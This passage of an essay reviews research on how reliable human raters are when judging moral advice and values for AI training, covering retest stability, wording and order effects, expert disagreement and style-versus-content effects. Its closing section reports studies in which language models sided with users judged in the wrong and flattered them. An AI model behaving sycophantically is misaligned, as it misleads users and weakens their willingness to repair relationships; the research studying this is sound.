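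On divisive pairs, participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (a median of eight seconds, against six), so haste doesn't explain the wavering. They wavered most when the two patients were nearly equal by the participant's own apparent priorities. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found much the same. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed 6–20% of their answers to a repeated pair on average, and their answers to harder pairs were less stable.

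A changed answer isn't always an error. Klingefjord and colleagues expect people's values to improve as they learn, so a rater who has become wiser since last week should answer some questions differently. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied increasingly on the feature they considered most important. These participants may have worked out what they thought, or they may have been tired, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

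In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas about killing one person to save five, then asked the same questions again six to eight days later. On a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint. Those that crossed it moved by an average of 3.6 points. More than half of the participants reversed their judgment on at least one dilemma.

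In a third round, 241 of these people answered again and said whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them in the meantime. People who had changed an answer once were more likely to change it again, whereas changes made for good reasons should mostly have lasted. Less than a fifth of the changes came from participants who reported changing their minds through thought or discussion. This looks more like wavering than learning, though people may not notice or remember all their reasons.

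In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that judgments about dilemmas, such as those involving runaway trolleys, were about as stable as answers to two standard questionnaires about moral views. One might have expected the dilemma judgments to be less stable, because the dilemmas are stranger than ordinary questions.

The retest closest to actual training data is a small one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Ten people chose between pairs of AI replies, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices that participants had marked as only "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out when they tested their models. The moral graph trial didn't repeat its judgments, so nobody knows whether they would be more consistent.

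### Does the moral word in the question matter?

Researchers ask whether an act is wrong, forbidden, inappropriate or blameworthy, and treat the answers as comparable. *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) tested that assumption on 740 Americans, who read 15 short stories about questionable behaviour. Each participant saw only one of the four words, with or without "morally" before it, and rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that it described the behaviour.

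The choice of word made little difference to average ratings, which ranged from 5.45 for "blameworthy" to 5.81 for "wrong". Adding "morally" lowered them by 0.19. The choice mattered most in stories about taboo or disgusting acts, where it changed how strongly people condemned an act but not which side of the midpoint their ratings fell on.

The order of the stories sometimes mattered more. The study included three versions of the trolley problem, in which someone kills one person to save five. Participants' average condemnation of the killings was 3.73 when they first read the version where someone diverts the train onto a side track, and 4.90 when they read that version last. This gap of 1.17 points is larger than the 0.71 between "inappropriate" and "blameworthy" in the stories about taboo acts. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested the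 same people under different framings of moral questions and concluded that such effects count against the reliability of some moral judgments.

The 2010 experiment does not show that "wiser" could be swapped for "better" or "more useful" without changing the answers, because all four of its words express disapproval of a single act, while "wiser" compares two values that may both be good. A direct test would give different raters the same pair of cards and vary the word in the question. Randomising the order of the stories would also be a simple precaution.

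### What averaging can fix

A low figure for single raters doesn't rule out a reliable crowd, since averaging four raters raised the ICC from 0.5 to 0.8 in the earlier example. For any number of raters, let T be the variance that comes from some cards appealing more to raters in general, and E the variance that comes from each rater's own departures from the general view. The reliability of a single rater is r = T / (T + E). If we average k raters whose departures are independent, T stays the same and E shrinks to E/k, so the reliability of the average is

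R = T / (T + E/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. For r = 0.3 and ten raters, R = 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81.

| Number of raters | Reliability of their average, if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.96 |

A reliability of 0.81 means that if a second group of ten raters scored the same cards, their averages would correlate with the first group's at about 0.81. It doesn't mean that the average is right 81% of the time.

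Kappa can serve as a rough substitute for r. At the 0.32 that Shafiei and colleagues found, it would take nine raters to reach a reliability of 0.8. At the roughly 0.18 in *Pancasila-Dilemmas*, it would take 19, and the five people who answered each dilemma would reach only about 0.52. The formula can also estimate a single rater's reliability from the overall figure. Liu and colleagues describe the overall reliability of their message ratings, 0.82, as excellent, but with 20 ratings per message this corresponds to about 0.19 for a single rater.

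Anyone who collects enough ratings can therefore get a repeatable score, even for moral questions. But besides carelessness and wavering, E includes lasting differences in what people value, such as those between participants who consistently favoured different kidney patients. Averaging those differences gives a precise estimate of average opinion in the raters' population, and Indonesian raters might produce a different but equally repeatable score from American raters. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) treats moral disagreement between annotators as meaningful for this reason, and warns that majority labels can obscure minority views.

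T is also a problem because it includes any bias that raters share. Suppose that, of the 0.3 in the example, only 0.1 comes from how wise the values are, and 0.2 comes from a liking for values that sound familiar, unrelated to wisdom. One rater's scores then correlate with wisdom at √0.1, or about 0.32. For the average of ten raters, the correlation is √(0.1 / 0.37), or about 0.52. With more raters it approaches a limit of √(0.1 / 0.3), or about 0.58, because two-thirds of the variance that the raters agree on comes from familiarity.

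## Do experts agree among themselves, and do lay raters agree with them?

Lay raters' average scores can be perfectly repeatable and still reflect little more than what sounds familiar. One way to check for this is to compare them with the ratings of people who deal with moral or personal problems for a living, such as ethicists, therapists and clergy. But this works only if the experts mostly agree, because a lay rater can't agree with two psychiatrists who give opposite verdicts on the same reply.

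### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues tested expert agreement in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis and suicidal thoughts, and had GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 reply to each. Without knowing which model had written each reply, three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 on eight five-point scales that had a written description for each score. Beforehand, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

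| What the psychiatrists rated | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries (how clearly the reply states an AI's limits) | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

On the other three scales, reliability for one rater is between 0.20 and 0.28. By the paper's own standard, all the figures for one rater are poor, and most of the averages are only fair. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.8 would require averaging ratings from 10 such psychiatrists on active listening and 42 on boundaries. Psychiatrists often disagree even about patients they have met, which makes these results less surprising. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the US diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

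According to the abstract, disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but in the paper's table it was marginally higher on replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The three psychiatrists' scores for a reply lay an average of 0.602 points from their mean for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. For comparison, if two psychiatrists give a reply a 4 and the third gives it a 5, the average distance is 0.44. So even on suicide, the psychiatrists were usually within about a point of one another.

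The ICCs are low partly because the replies differed even less than the raters did. The published figures imply that the replies' underlying scores varied by only about 0.4 of a point around their mean, presumably because all four models write fairly competent replies. The study therefore shows that psychiatrists disagree about the finer distinctions, not that they can't tell a dangerous reply from a good one. But developers increasingly need raters to make those finer distinctions as models improve.

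Interviews with the psychiatrists explain much of the disagreement about boundaries. Expert A cared most about whether a reply could hurt someone, and was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Expert C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A scored as 4. Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make someone close the chat and not try again.

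Jafari and colleagues are partly right to conclude that more discussion wouldn't resolve such differences, because one of the experts would have to give up a clinical outlook. A rule wouldn't settle whether an explicit reminder helps someone in crisis, and A and C really do disagree about that. But a rule could easily settle whether "good boundaries" requires such a reminder, much as the rule about explicit commands settled when an android is disobedient.

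Some of the disagreement also matters less for training than it seems to. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the researchers describe as worse than chance. Alpha can fall below zero when one rater is consistently harsher than another, because A's 4 and C's 2 for the same reply are further apart than two scores drawn at random from everyone's ratings tend to be, since those may come from the same rater. A and C may still have preferred the same replies. If they had compared replies in pairs, as raters usually do for a reward model, C's harshness would have cancelled out. The researchers report only the version of the ICC that counts differences in harshness as disagreement, so we can't tell how well the psychiatrists' rankings matched.

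The paper also describes the two harm scales inconsistently, first saying that 5 is the best score on every scale and later that a high score for harm means more harm. C averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, which the researchers take as a sign that C was consistently strict. That would mean C thought nearly every reply was about as harmful as the scale allowed, including replies about ADHD. If 5 was the best score, C thought nearly all of them were harmless, and the low reliability for harm would come partly from scores bunched at the top of the scale, much like the kappa of zero for two checkers who said yes to nearly everything.

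### Why did counselling experts in Germany agree more?

In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, Hallmen and André (2026) report much better agreement among experts. They studied whether small language models could predict how experts would rate practice conversations at a German university. Medical students advised a patient about a tick bite, or a parent hesitant about vaccinating a baby. Trainee teachers talked to parents about problems at school. Actors or fellow students played the patients and parents.

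Four school counselling experts each rated the same 24 parent–teacher conversations for helpfulness. The ICC was 0.53 for a single expert's ratings and 0.82 for the average of all four. The average of three experts, the size of the psychiatric panel, would have had an ICC of about 0.77. Two experts gave identical scores 47% of the time and scores within a point of each other 97% of the time. For the medical conversations, the reported ICCs are 0.80 for tick bites and between 0.77 and 0.85 for vaccination.

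These figures come from small samples. The second expert on tick bites rated only 15% of the conversations, or about nine. In a set of six vaccination conversations, all four experts rated five. Alpha for that set was just 0.24, even though 94% of the paired scores were within a point of each other. Hallmen and André attribute the low alpha to how little the scores there varied.

Both groups had a written scale, so the scale can't explain why the vaccination experts agreed more than the psychiatrists. The choice of experts probably matters more. Jafari and colleagues deliberately picked psychiatrists with different specialties, theoretical leanings and patients, while the vaccination experts were experienced examiners who had long shared a way of rating and had partly worked it out together. The vaccination experts also judged whole conversations, in which they could see how the other person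 reacted, while the psychiatrists had one reply and had to imagine who was reading it. As Expert B told the interviewers, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The students in one study probably also differed more in skill than the four leading AI models in the other. Since the studies differ in all these ways at once, it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributes.

The examiners' agreement also doesn't show that they were right. The medical rating materials reward techniques such as naming the patient's emotions and rephrasing what the patient said. Examiners who had learned to value these techniques would agree about who used them well, even if patients found them irritating.

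In the Berlin wisdom paradigm, a psychological research method, people talk through a hard life problem and trained raters score their answers against fixed criteria, such as whether the speaker recognises uncertainty and allows for differences in values. Raters can learn to apply these criteria consistently, but someone who thinks wisdom sometimes calls for a firm answer could accept every score and still deny that the highest-scoring answer was the wisest. The criteria also differ from Klingefjord and colleagues' definition of a wiser value, because an answer could allow for many values without showing how any of them fit together.

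### The patient and the examiner

In the German medical data, the person playing the patient or parent also rated each conversation on the same scale as the expert. These people weren't experts in communication, but they weren't quite ordinary raters either, since they had prepared for the role. Their ratings correlated with the expert's at 0.33 for tick bites and 0.47 for vaccination. The students' ratings of their own performance correlated less closely with the expert's, at 0.31 and 0.29.

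These correlations understate the agreement between the two points of view, because each rating contains noise. In the standard model of measurement error,

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of one rating × reliability of the other)

If the expert's reliability is 0.8, in line with the reported ICCs, and the patient's is also 0.8, the underlying correlations are 0.33 / 0.8 = 0.41 and 0.47 / 0.8 = 0.59. If the patient's reliability is only 0.4, the correlations rise to 0.58 and 0.83. The patient's actual reliability is unknown because each conversation had only one patient. So patients and experts may have valued somewhat different things, or they may have valued much the same things while the patients rated less consistently. Averaging ratings from a crowd could fix the inconsistency but not a difference in what patients and experts value.

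When the examiner and the patient disagree, the examiner isn't obviously right. The examiner knows more about how to run a consultation, but the patient has a better idea of whether the student's sympathy felt genuine. An ordinary rater reading an AI's advice to a stranger has neither the examiner's knowledge nor the patient's firsthand experience.

The language models matched the experts slightly better than the patients did. Hallmen and André had four small models score the transcripts, then trained a simple statistical model to predict experts' ratings from these scores and some facial and vocal data. When it was trained only on the other two sets of conversations, its predictions correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.49 for tick bites and 0.52 for vaccination. Evidently the experts reward some things that different kinds of conversation share and that a machine can detect. If those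 are the right things to reward, this could be useful to developers who can't afford many experts.

### When similar percentages don't mean agreement

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) is the study that comes closest to comparing lay and expert judgments of moral advice. It used 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In one, a man has hidden from his spouse of ten years, a doctor who works long hours, a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month. GPT-4 answered each dilemma in roughly Appiah's style and length. The study recruited 100 people online, 69 MBA students, and a panel of academics and clergy, 17 of whom responded. Some participants scored one piece of advice at a time. Others saw Appiah's and GPT-4's advice together, without being told who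 or what had written each, and chose the more useful.

The online participants chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, the MBA students 51.3% and the experts 55.5%. Lay people have also preferred AI advice in several other studies. The three percentages measure only how often each group chose GPT-4's advice. The groups may have chosen it for different dilemmas, so the percentages don't establish that lay people and experts judge moral advice alike.

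Suppose most online participants preferred GPT-4 on 12 of the 20 dilemmas and most experts preferred it on 11, roughly as the percentages suggest. If the experts' 11 were all among the participants' 12, the groups would agree on 19 dilemmas. If the two sets overlapped as little as possible, they would agree on only three. If the groups chose independently at those rates, they would agree on about 10.

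Even the experts' overall percentage is very uncertain, because only 11 of them chose between the two pieces of advice. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), an earlier report on the same data, lists 61 choices for GPT-4 and 49 for Appiah. In the 2026 paper, the 95% confidence interval for the share of choices favoring GPT-4 runs from about 34% to 75%, so experts could strongly prefer Appiah, or prefer GPT-4 even more than lay people do.

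Neither paper reports each panel's results for each dilemma. Meincke and colleagues have published their raw data, so other researchers could compare the panels, but they wouldn't learn much because the 110 expert choices amount to only five or six per dilemma, against about 26 from the online participants. If the two groups had identical views, with 60% of each favouring the same advice on every dilemma, a majority of five experts would choose that advice 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 lay people 85% of the time. The two majorities would match on 12 or 13 dilemmas out of 20, compared with 10 by chance. With 51 people from each group, they would match on about 17, which is far easier to distinguish from chance.

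The comparison is still worth making with more experts, because lay preferences seem to depend on the dilemma. In the paper's second experiment, 212 online participants saw both pieces of advice without labels. The published model implies that about 39% would choose GPT-4's advice on a dilemma one standard deviation less favourable to GPT-4 than average, and about 69% on a dilemma one standard deviation more favourable. The researchers could check whether experts also favoured GPT-4 on the dilemmas where lay people did.

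Comparing GPT-4 with Appiah also raises the question of which expert should set the standard. Appiah is a professor of philosophy and law who has written about ethics for decades, but more than half of the expert panel's choices went against him and would count as wrong if his answers were the standard.

### Do lay people prefer a philosopher's answer?

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked lay people to judge experts' work. They gave professional philosophers, lay people and six language models 12 new moral scenarios padded with irrelevant detail. Each respondent had to identify which features of the situation mattered, say how much each mattered, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Then 586 online participants with no special training compared the answers in pairs. These raters did not prefer the philosophers' answers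 to the lay people's on any of the five tasks.

The judges weren't choosing at random. On identifying what mattered, an answer by Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated 41% chance of beating a lay person's, and the judges also rated another model detectably lower than lay people, even though its chance was about 47%. So a clear preference for the philosophers' answers would probably have shown up in the results. The philosophers' best result, on reaching a clear conclusion, corresponds to only about a 52% chance of beating a lay person's answer.

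Kilov and colleagues suggest that lay people reasoned about as well as philosophers on these scenarios. They may have, especially since the researchers chose the best lay answer to each scenario from several, though the philosophers' answers went through a similar selection, from three per scenario. But the conclusion follows only if the judges could recognise good moral reasoning. If they couldn't, they might have rated the two groups equally even though the philosophers reasoned better. Asking philosophers to judge the same pairs as a second panel would help separate these explanations. If they clearly preferred their colleagues' answers, at least one panel would have to be misjudging the reasoning, possibly the philosophers, who might just like the way other philosophers write.

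The judges also agreed with each other less than the raw percentage suggests. On average, about 73% of the judges in each comparison sided with the majority. Each comparison had about nine judges, and if nine judges chose by flipping coins, the majority would include about 64% of them on average. Kilov and colleagues confirm that the judges did better than chance, but 73% is much closer to 64% than to unanimity.

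Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *When AI Gives Advice*. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline, and compared the comment with the most votes with one whose score was at the 90th percentile for that thread. The raters were 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, therapists, personal trainers and recruiters. On average, they rated the top comment higher on all six measures, in agreement with the forum's votes.

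This is only weak evidence that lay people agree with experts. Kumar and colleagues call the raters experts but concede that they may not technically be. A personal trainer doesn't obviously know more about a stranger's procrastination than a forum of people trying to overcome their own. A comment's votes also depend on who saw it and when. Finally, the result concerns averages over many posts, so the raters may have disagreed with the forum about a large share of individual comments.

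These raters' preferences also depended on the question. In a second study, with 49 people from similar jobs, the researchers had an AI revise both human comments and AI replies. The raters most often favoured the revised human comments when asked which was best overall, but the revised AI replies when asked which would help most over the next few months. Since people who give advice for a living changed their ranking when asked about the longer term, two groups of raters may differ partly because they take "better" or "wiser" to mean different things.

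### Are philosophers harder to sway?

Even if experts disagree, their judgments might depend less on irrelevant details than lay people's do. When experiments showed that trivial changes in a scenario could shift people's moral intuitions, some philosophers replied that the participants were lay people and that trained philosophers might do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the expertise defence and says it is fairly easy to test.

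Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order in which people read moral dilemmas affects their judgments. One pair compared saving five people by diverting a trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person, with saving them by pushing a man into its path. People who read about the pushing first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The effect was about as large for philosophers as for the comparison groups. The order also affected which general principles philosophers later endorsed, including ones they might use to justify their verdicts. One was the doctrine of double effect, under which using a person's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect.

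In their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors who specialised in ethics, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects. To give philosophers a better chance of doing well, they used famous cases that most philosophers would recognise. They also told half of all participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

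They also tested the effect of wording, using two versions of a public health dilemma in which a disease will kill 800 people. In the first version, one programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. The second version describes the same programmes by how many would die. People tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths, although the outcomes are identical.

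Order and wording affected the philosophers substantially, and at least as much as they affected the other academics. The delay didn't help, and neither did knowing the cases, having a stable opinion beforehand or claiming expertise on these problems.

This is strong evidence against assuming that training in ethics protects people from such effects, but it doesn't show that philosophers are no better than ordinary raters. Most of the comparison group had PhDs, and 15 seconds is a short time to reconsider a moral view. A quick verdict on a trolley problem is also quite different from a careful assessment of advice. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence better than other groups, including schoolteachers. Someone could be good at finding flaws in moral advice and still be swayed by what they read just before it.

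Effects like these can make lay people and experts appear to agree more or less than they do. If both groups read the dilemmas in the same order, and the order pushes both the same way, their verdicts will match more often for a reason unrelated to the merits. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) varied whether the person facing the dilemma was the reader or somebody else. According to Schwitzgebel and Cushman's summary, this changed philosophers' judgments by about as much as other people's, but in the opposite direction. A lay person could therefore appear to disagree with an expert only because of who faced the dilemma. A fair comparison would show both groups the same versions of each dilemma and randomise the order for every rater.

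## Are raters judging the moral content or the way it is written?

Raters who compare two statements of a moral value can judge the reasons only as they are worded, so a text may win votes because it is more fluent, longer or warmer, rather than for its reasons. Wording is harder to control than the order in which people read two dilemmas, which is easy to randomise. Much of the evidence comes from studies in which people compared moral texts written by humans with ones written by language models. The models were early ones, so the studies are weak evidence of how well current models handle ethics, but they are still informative about raters.

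### Ten pairs of explanations

For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) recruited a sample of US adults representative in age, gender and ethnicity. The 286 people in the final sample compared ten pairs of short explanations of why an act is or isn't wrong. Five of the acts were moral offences, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. In each pair, a student in an introductory philosophy course had written one explanation and GPT-4 the other.

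The researchers gave the students some advantages. They picked the best answers from a pool of 68 students but used GPT-4's first answer every time. They also corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and deleted phrases like "in my opinion". Raters didn't know a machine was involved, and only seven guessed.

Raters answered ten questions about each pair, such as which response they agreed with more, and could say they had no preference. The table shows the number of pairs on which the average rater chose GPT-4, minus the number on which they chose the student.

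| Question | GPT-4's average lead, in pairs out of ten |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 3.0 |
| More rational | 2.4 |
| Agree with more | 2.1 |
| More trustworthy | 1.5 |
| More virtuous | 1.2 |
| Fairer | 1.1 |
| More compassionate | 0.0 |

Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large, which is true in the sense that most raters favored the same side, though not by much. A rater with a lead of 2.1 and no ties would have agreed with GPT-4 on about six pairs and with the student on about four.

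The explanations of the robbery show why the result is hard to interpret. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man and taken money from "a hard-working person" to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the robber had violated the victim's right to safety and "personal autonomy", and that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction and harm. GPT-4's answer sounds more like a textbook, but its reasons are arguably better too. It treats the threat as what made the robbery wrong, while the student's answer relies partly on the victim being hard-working, which isn't in the scenario and doesn't matter, since robbing a lazy man would be just as bad. A rater who chose GPT-4's answer may have noticed this difference or may have just liked the vocabulary.

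GPT-4's answers were also longer, averaging 405 characters to the students' 324. The researchers had told GPT-4 to stay under 600 characters, and they varied the line spacing to make the difference less obvious, but they chose not to match the lengths because they wanted answers typical of what users see. When they later revealed that a chatbot had written one text in each pair, 70% of raters named word choice as a difference between the two, and 70% named length.

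Two details suggest that raters weren't responding only to style. They gave GPT-4 no advantage on compassion, so they weren't simply favouring it on every measure. They also preferred GPT-4 more strongly on the moral offences than on the breaches of convention, with a median lead of 0.9 pairs out of five against 0.4. Yet they were slightly better at spotting its text on the breaches of convention (73% correct, against 70%). If a recognisable chatbot style had produced the preference, it should have been strongest where the style was easiest to recognise. With only five pairs of each kind, though, this difference could easily be chance.

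*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, Scientific Reports, takes the opposite view. Aharoni and colleagues had already acknowledged that style and content may be hard to separate, since people use word choice to infer what a message means and how good it is. They suggested matching the lengths or even having both sides express their moral responses as illustrations. Style very likely influenced the ratings, but the original ten pairs can't show whether it accounts for the whole preference, because both the wording and the reasons differed in each pair.

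### Advice on 50 dilemmas

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues first had 501 US adults rate moral explanations by other people and by GPT-3.5-turbo. The model's explanations scored a little higher. Then 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", some of it by Appiah and some by GPT-4o. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but the two did not differ significantly on nuance.

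GPT-4o also used more moral and more positive words than Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, this could explain some of its higher scores but not all of them. Style could still explain the rest, since counting positive words doesn't capture rhythm, structure or a reassuring manner. When Meincke and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate one of Appiah's replies, online participants still favoured GPT-4's version, so a rough match in style didn't remove the preference.

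The nuance result is the most relevant to wisdom, because a value that balances another against competing concerns has to be nuanced in some sense. If pleasant wording had raised every score, it should have raised this one too. Either raters found the two about equally nuanced, or they couldn't tell the difference. The second possibility may also explain why Kilov and colleagues' judges didn't prefer the philosophers.

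The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus leans towards the second kind of explanation. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he objects that someone who reads quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. This is a reasonable worry about any paid raters, but it doesn't show that Appiah's answers were better, since people can think for a long time and still be wrong. In the same article, Christian Terwiesch, one of Meincke's co-authors, makes the more general point that someone who is good at persuading people can also persuade them that the advice is good, which makes the appeal of moral advice hard to separate from its delivery.

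### The same reasons in different words

To separate the effect of the moral content from that of the writing, researchers need to vary the reasons and the wording independently. For the robbery, they would need four texts, with the student's reasons and GPT-4's reasons each written in both the student's wording and GPT-4's. Suppose different raters scored each text from 0 to 10, with these invented results.

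| | Student's wording | GPT-4's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Student's reasons | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4's reasons | 5.5 | 6.5 |

Aharoni and colleagues compared only the top-left and bottom-right texts, whose ratings differ by 1.5 points. The ratings of the other two texts show that wording accounts for 1.0 of that gap and reasons for 0.5. If the 6.0 and the 5.5 were swapped, the gap would still be 1.5, but reasons would account for most of it.

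The same design would work for values cards, since the card about curiosity is written more warmly than the one about discipline. Someone could write a warm card about discipline, describing the pride of playing a piece that seemed impossible a month ago, and a dry card about curiosity, listing indicators of sustained interest. If raters still chose curiosity in every combination, the warmth of the original card would no longer plausibly explain their choice.

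It is hard to reword a text without changing its reasons. A formal version of the student's answer might leave out the hard-working victim, which would improve the argument as well as the prose. Independent checkers would have to compare the versions, which is difficult. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people check a model's rewrites for unintended changes, the two checkers agreed no better than chance. Length needs its own control, such as a version padded with sentences that add no reasons.

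Such a study would also need many more than ten dilemmas. The share of raters who correctly identified GPT-4's text ranged from 58% for an act of arson to 82% for someone trying on a shirt in a shop, so the pairs evidently differed a lot. Adding more raters would give a more precise measure of preferences on those ten pairs, but wouldn't show whether other pairs would give similar results.

Rewarding good writing can be reasonable, because when people write their own advice, a clear and well-organised answer is often a sign that they have thought about the problem. But a language model can write clearly about almost anything, so clarity is much weaker evidence of thought in its texts.

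Raters may also react to who they think wrote a text. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) had 230 people judge moral responses by humans and language models. People preferred the models' responses overall, but agreed less with the ones they believed a machine had written. *A moral Turing test* (2026) also reports that people agreed more with justifications they believed were human, regardless of who had written them. But participants guessed the source themselves, so they may instead have assumed that justifications they disliked came from a machine. Randomly labelling the same text as human or AI would show whether believing a machine wrote it lowers agreement.

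### Do people need a reason at all?

The wording of an argument would matter less if people hardly used the argument. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) again used the trolley problem, asking 1,269 participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five people. Before answering, each participant read advice for or against pushing, which the researchers had obtained from ChatGPT in December 2022. Some participants read the advice with ChatGPT's argument for it, and others read it with the argument removed. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

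| Advice | Thought pushing was right when advised to push | Thought pushing was right when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, recommendation only | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of about 50 points with an argument and about 56 points without one. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% interval of minus 16 to plus 3 points for the argument's contribution, so the argument added very little and may have made the advice slightly less effective.

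Adding an argument did make the advice seem more plausible. Among participants who followed ChatGPT's advice, those who had seen the argument rated its plausibility 4.31 out of 6, against 3.49 for those who had seen only the recommendation. For the moral advisor, the figures were 3.79 and 3.13. Participants also found identical advice more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT. Anyone who used the plausibility ratings to find out which advice influenced people would have wrongly concluded that the argument made the advice more influential.

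Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas distressing, accept almost any advice to escape them, and come up with reasons afterwards. A simpler explanation is that people facing an odd problem in a five-minute survey took the recommendation as a hint about the expected answer. The effect is probably also somewhat smaller than the table shows, because the researchers left out everyone who couldn't remember the advice or its source, and those people are unlikely to have followed it closely.

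The GPT-4 story read by the raters of discipline and curiosity also contains a recommendation, in the narrator's conclusion. If a bare recommendation moves people as much as a reasoned one, rewriting the story in plainer prose wouldn't protect raters from its influence. Researchers would have to remove the conclusion or give some raters the reversed story.

The effect may well be smaller for raters than for people on the bridge, since raters are judging a stranger's change of heart about a hobby and no lives are at stake. A study could test this by giving some raters only one sentence, saying that a person used to live by discipline, now lives by curiosity and feels wiser for it. If they approved as often as raters who read the whole story, the experiences in the story would not have affected the verdict.

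### Advice that takes the reader's side

Sycophancy in AI means agreeing with users or flattering them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes a case where someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top human reply explained that visitors to a park without trash cans are expected to take their trash home. GPT-4o sided with the person, and its reply began with their intentions.

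The study includes three experiments with 2,405 people. An earlier version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describes two of them in detail. In one, 804 people imagined that they had written a post and that the forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that sided with either them or the forum. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not.

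| Difference made by sycophantic replies, on a scale of 1 to 7 | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Repair meant actions such as apologising or changing one's own behaviour. The published percentages imply that, in the imagined conflict, participants' average belief that they were right rose from about 3.3 to about 5.3, so people went from thinking they were mostly wrong to mostly right. In both experiments, participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

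In the imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies separately from the verdict, so some people read a friendly reply that sided against them and others read a machine-like reply that took their side. The effects of sycophancy held across these styles, so participants were responding to the content, specifically to being told that they had done nothing wrong, rather than to a warm tone. Rewriting every reply in the same neutral prose would not change this bias.

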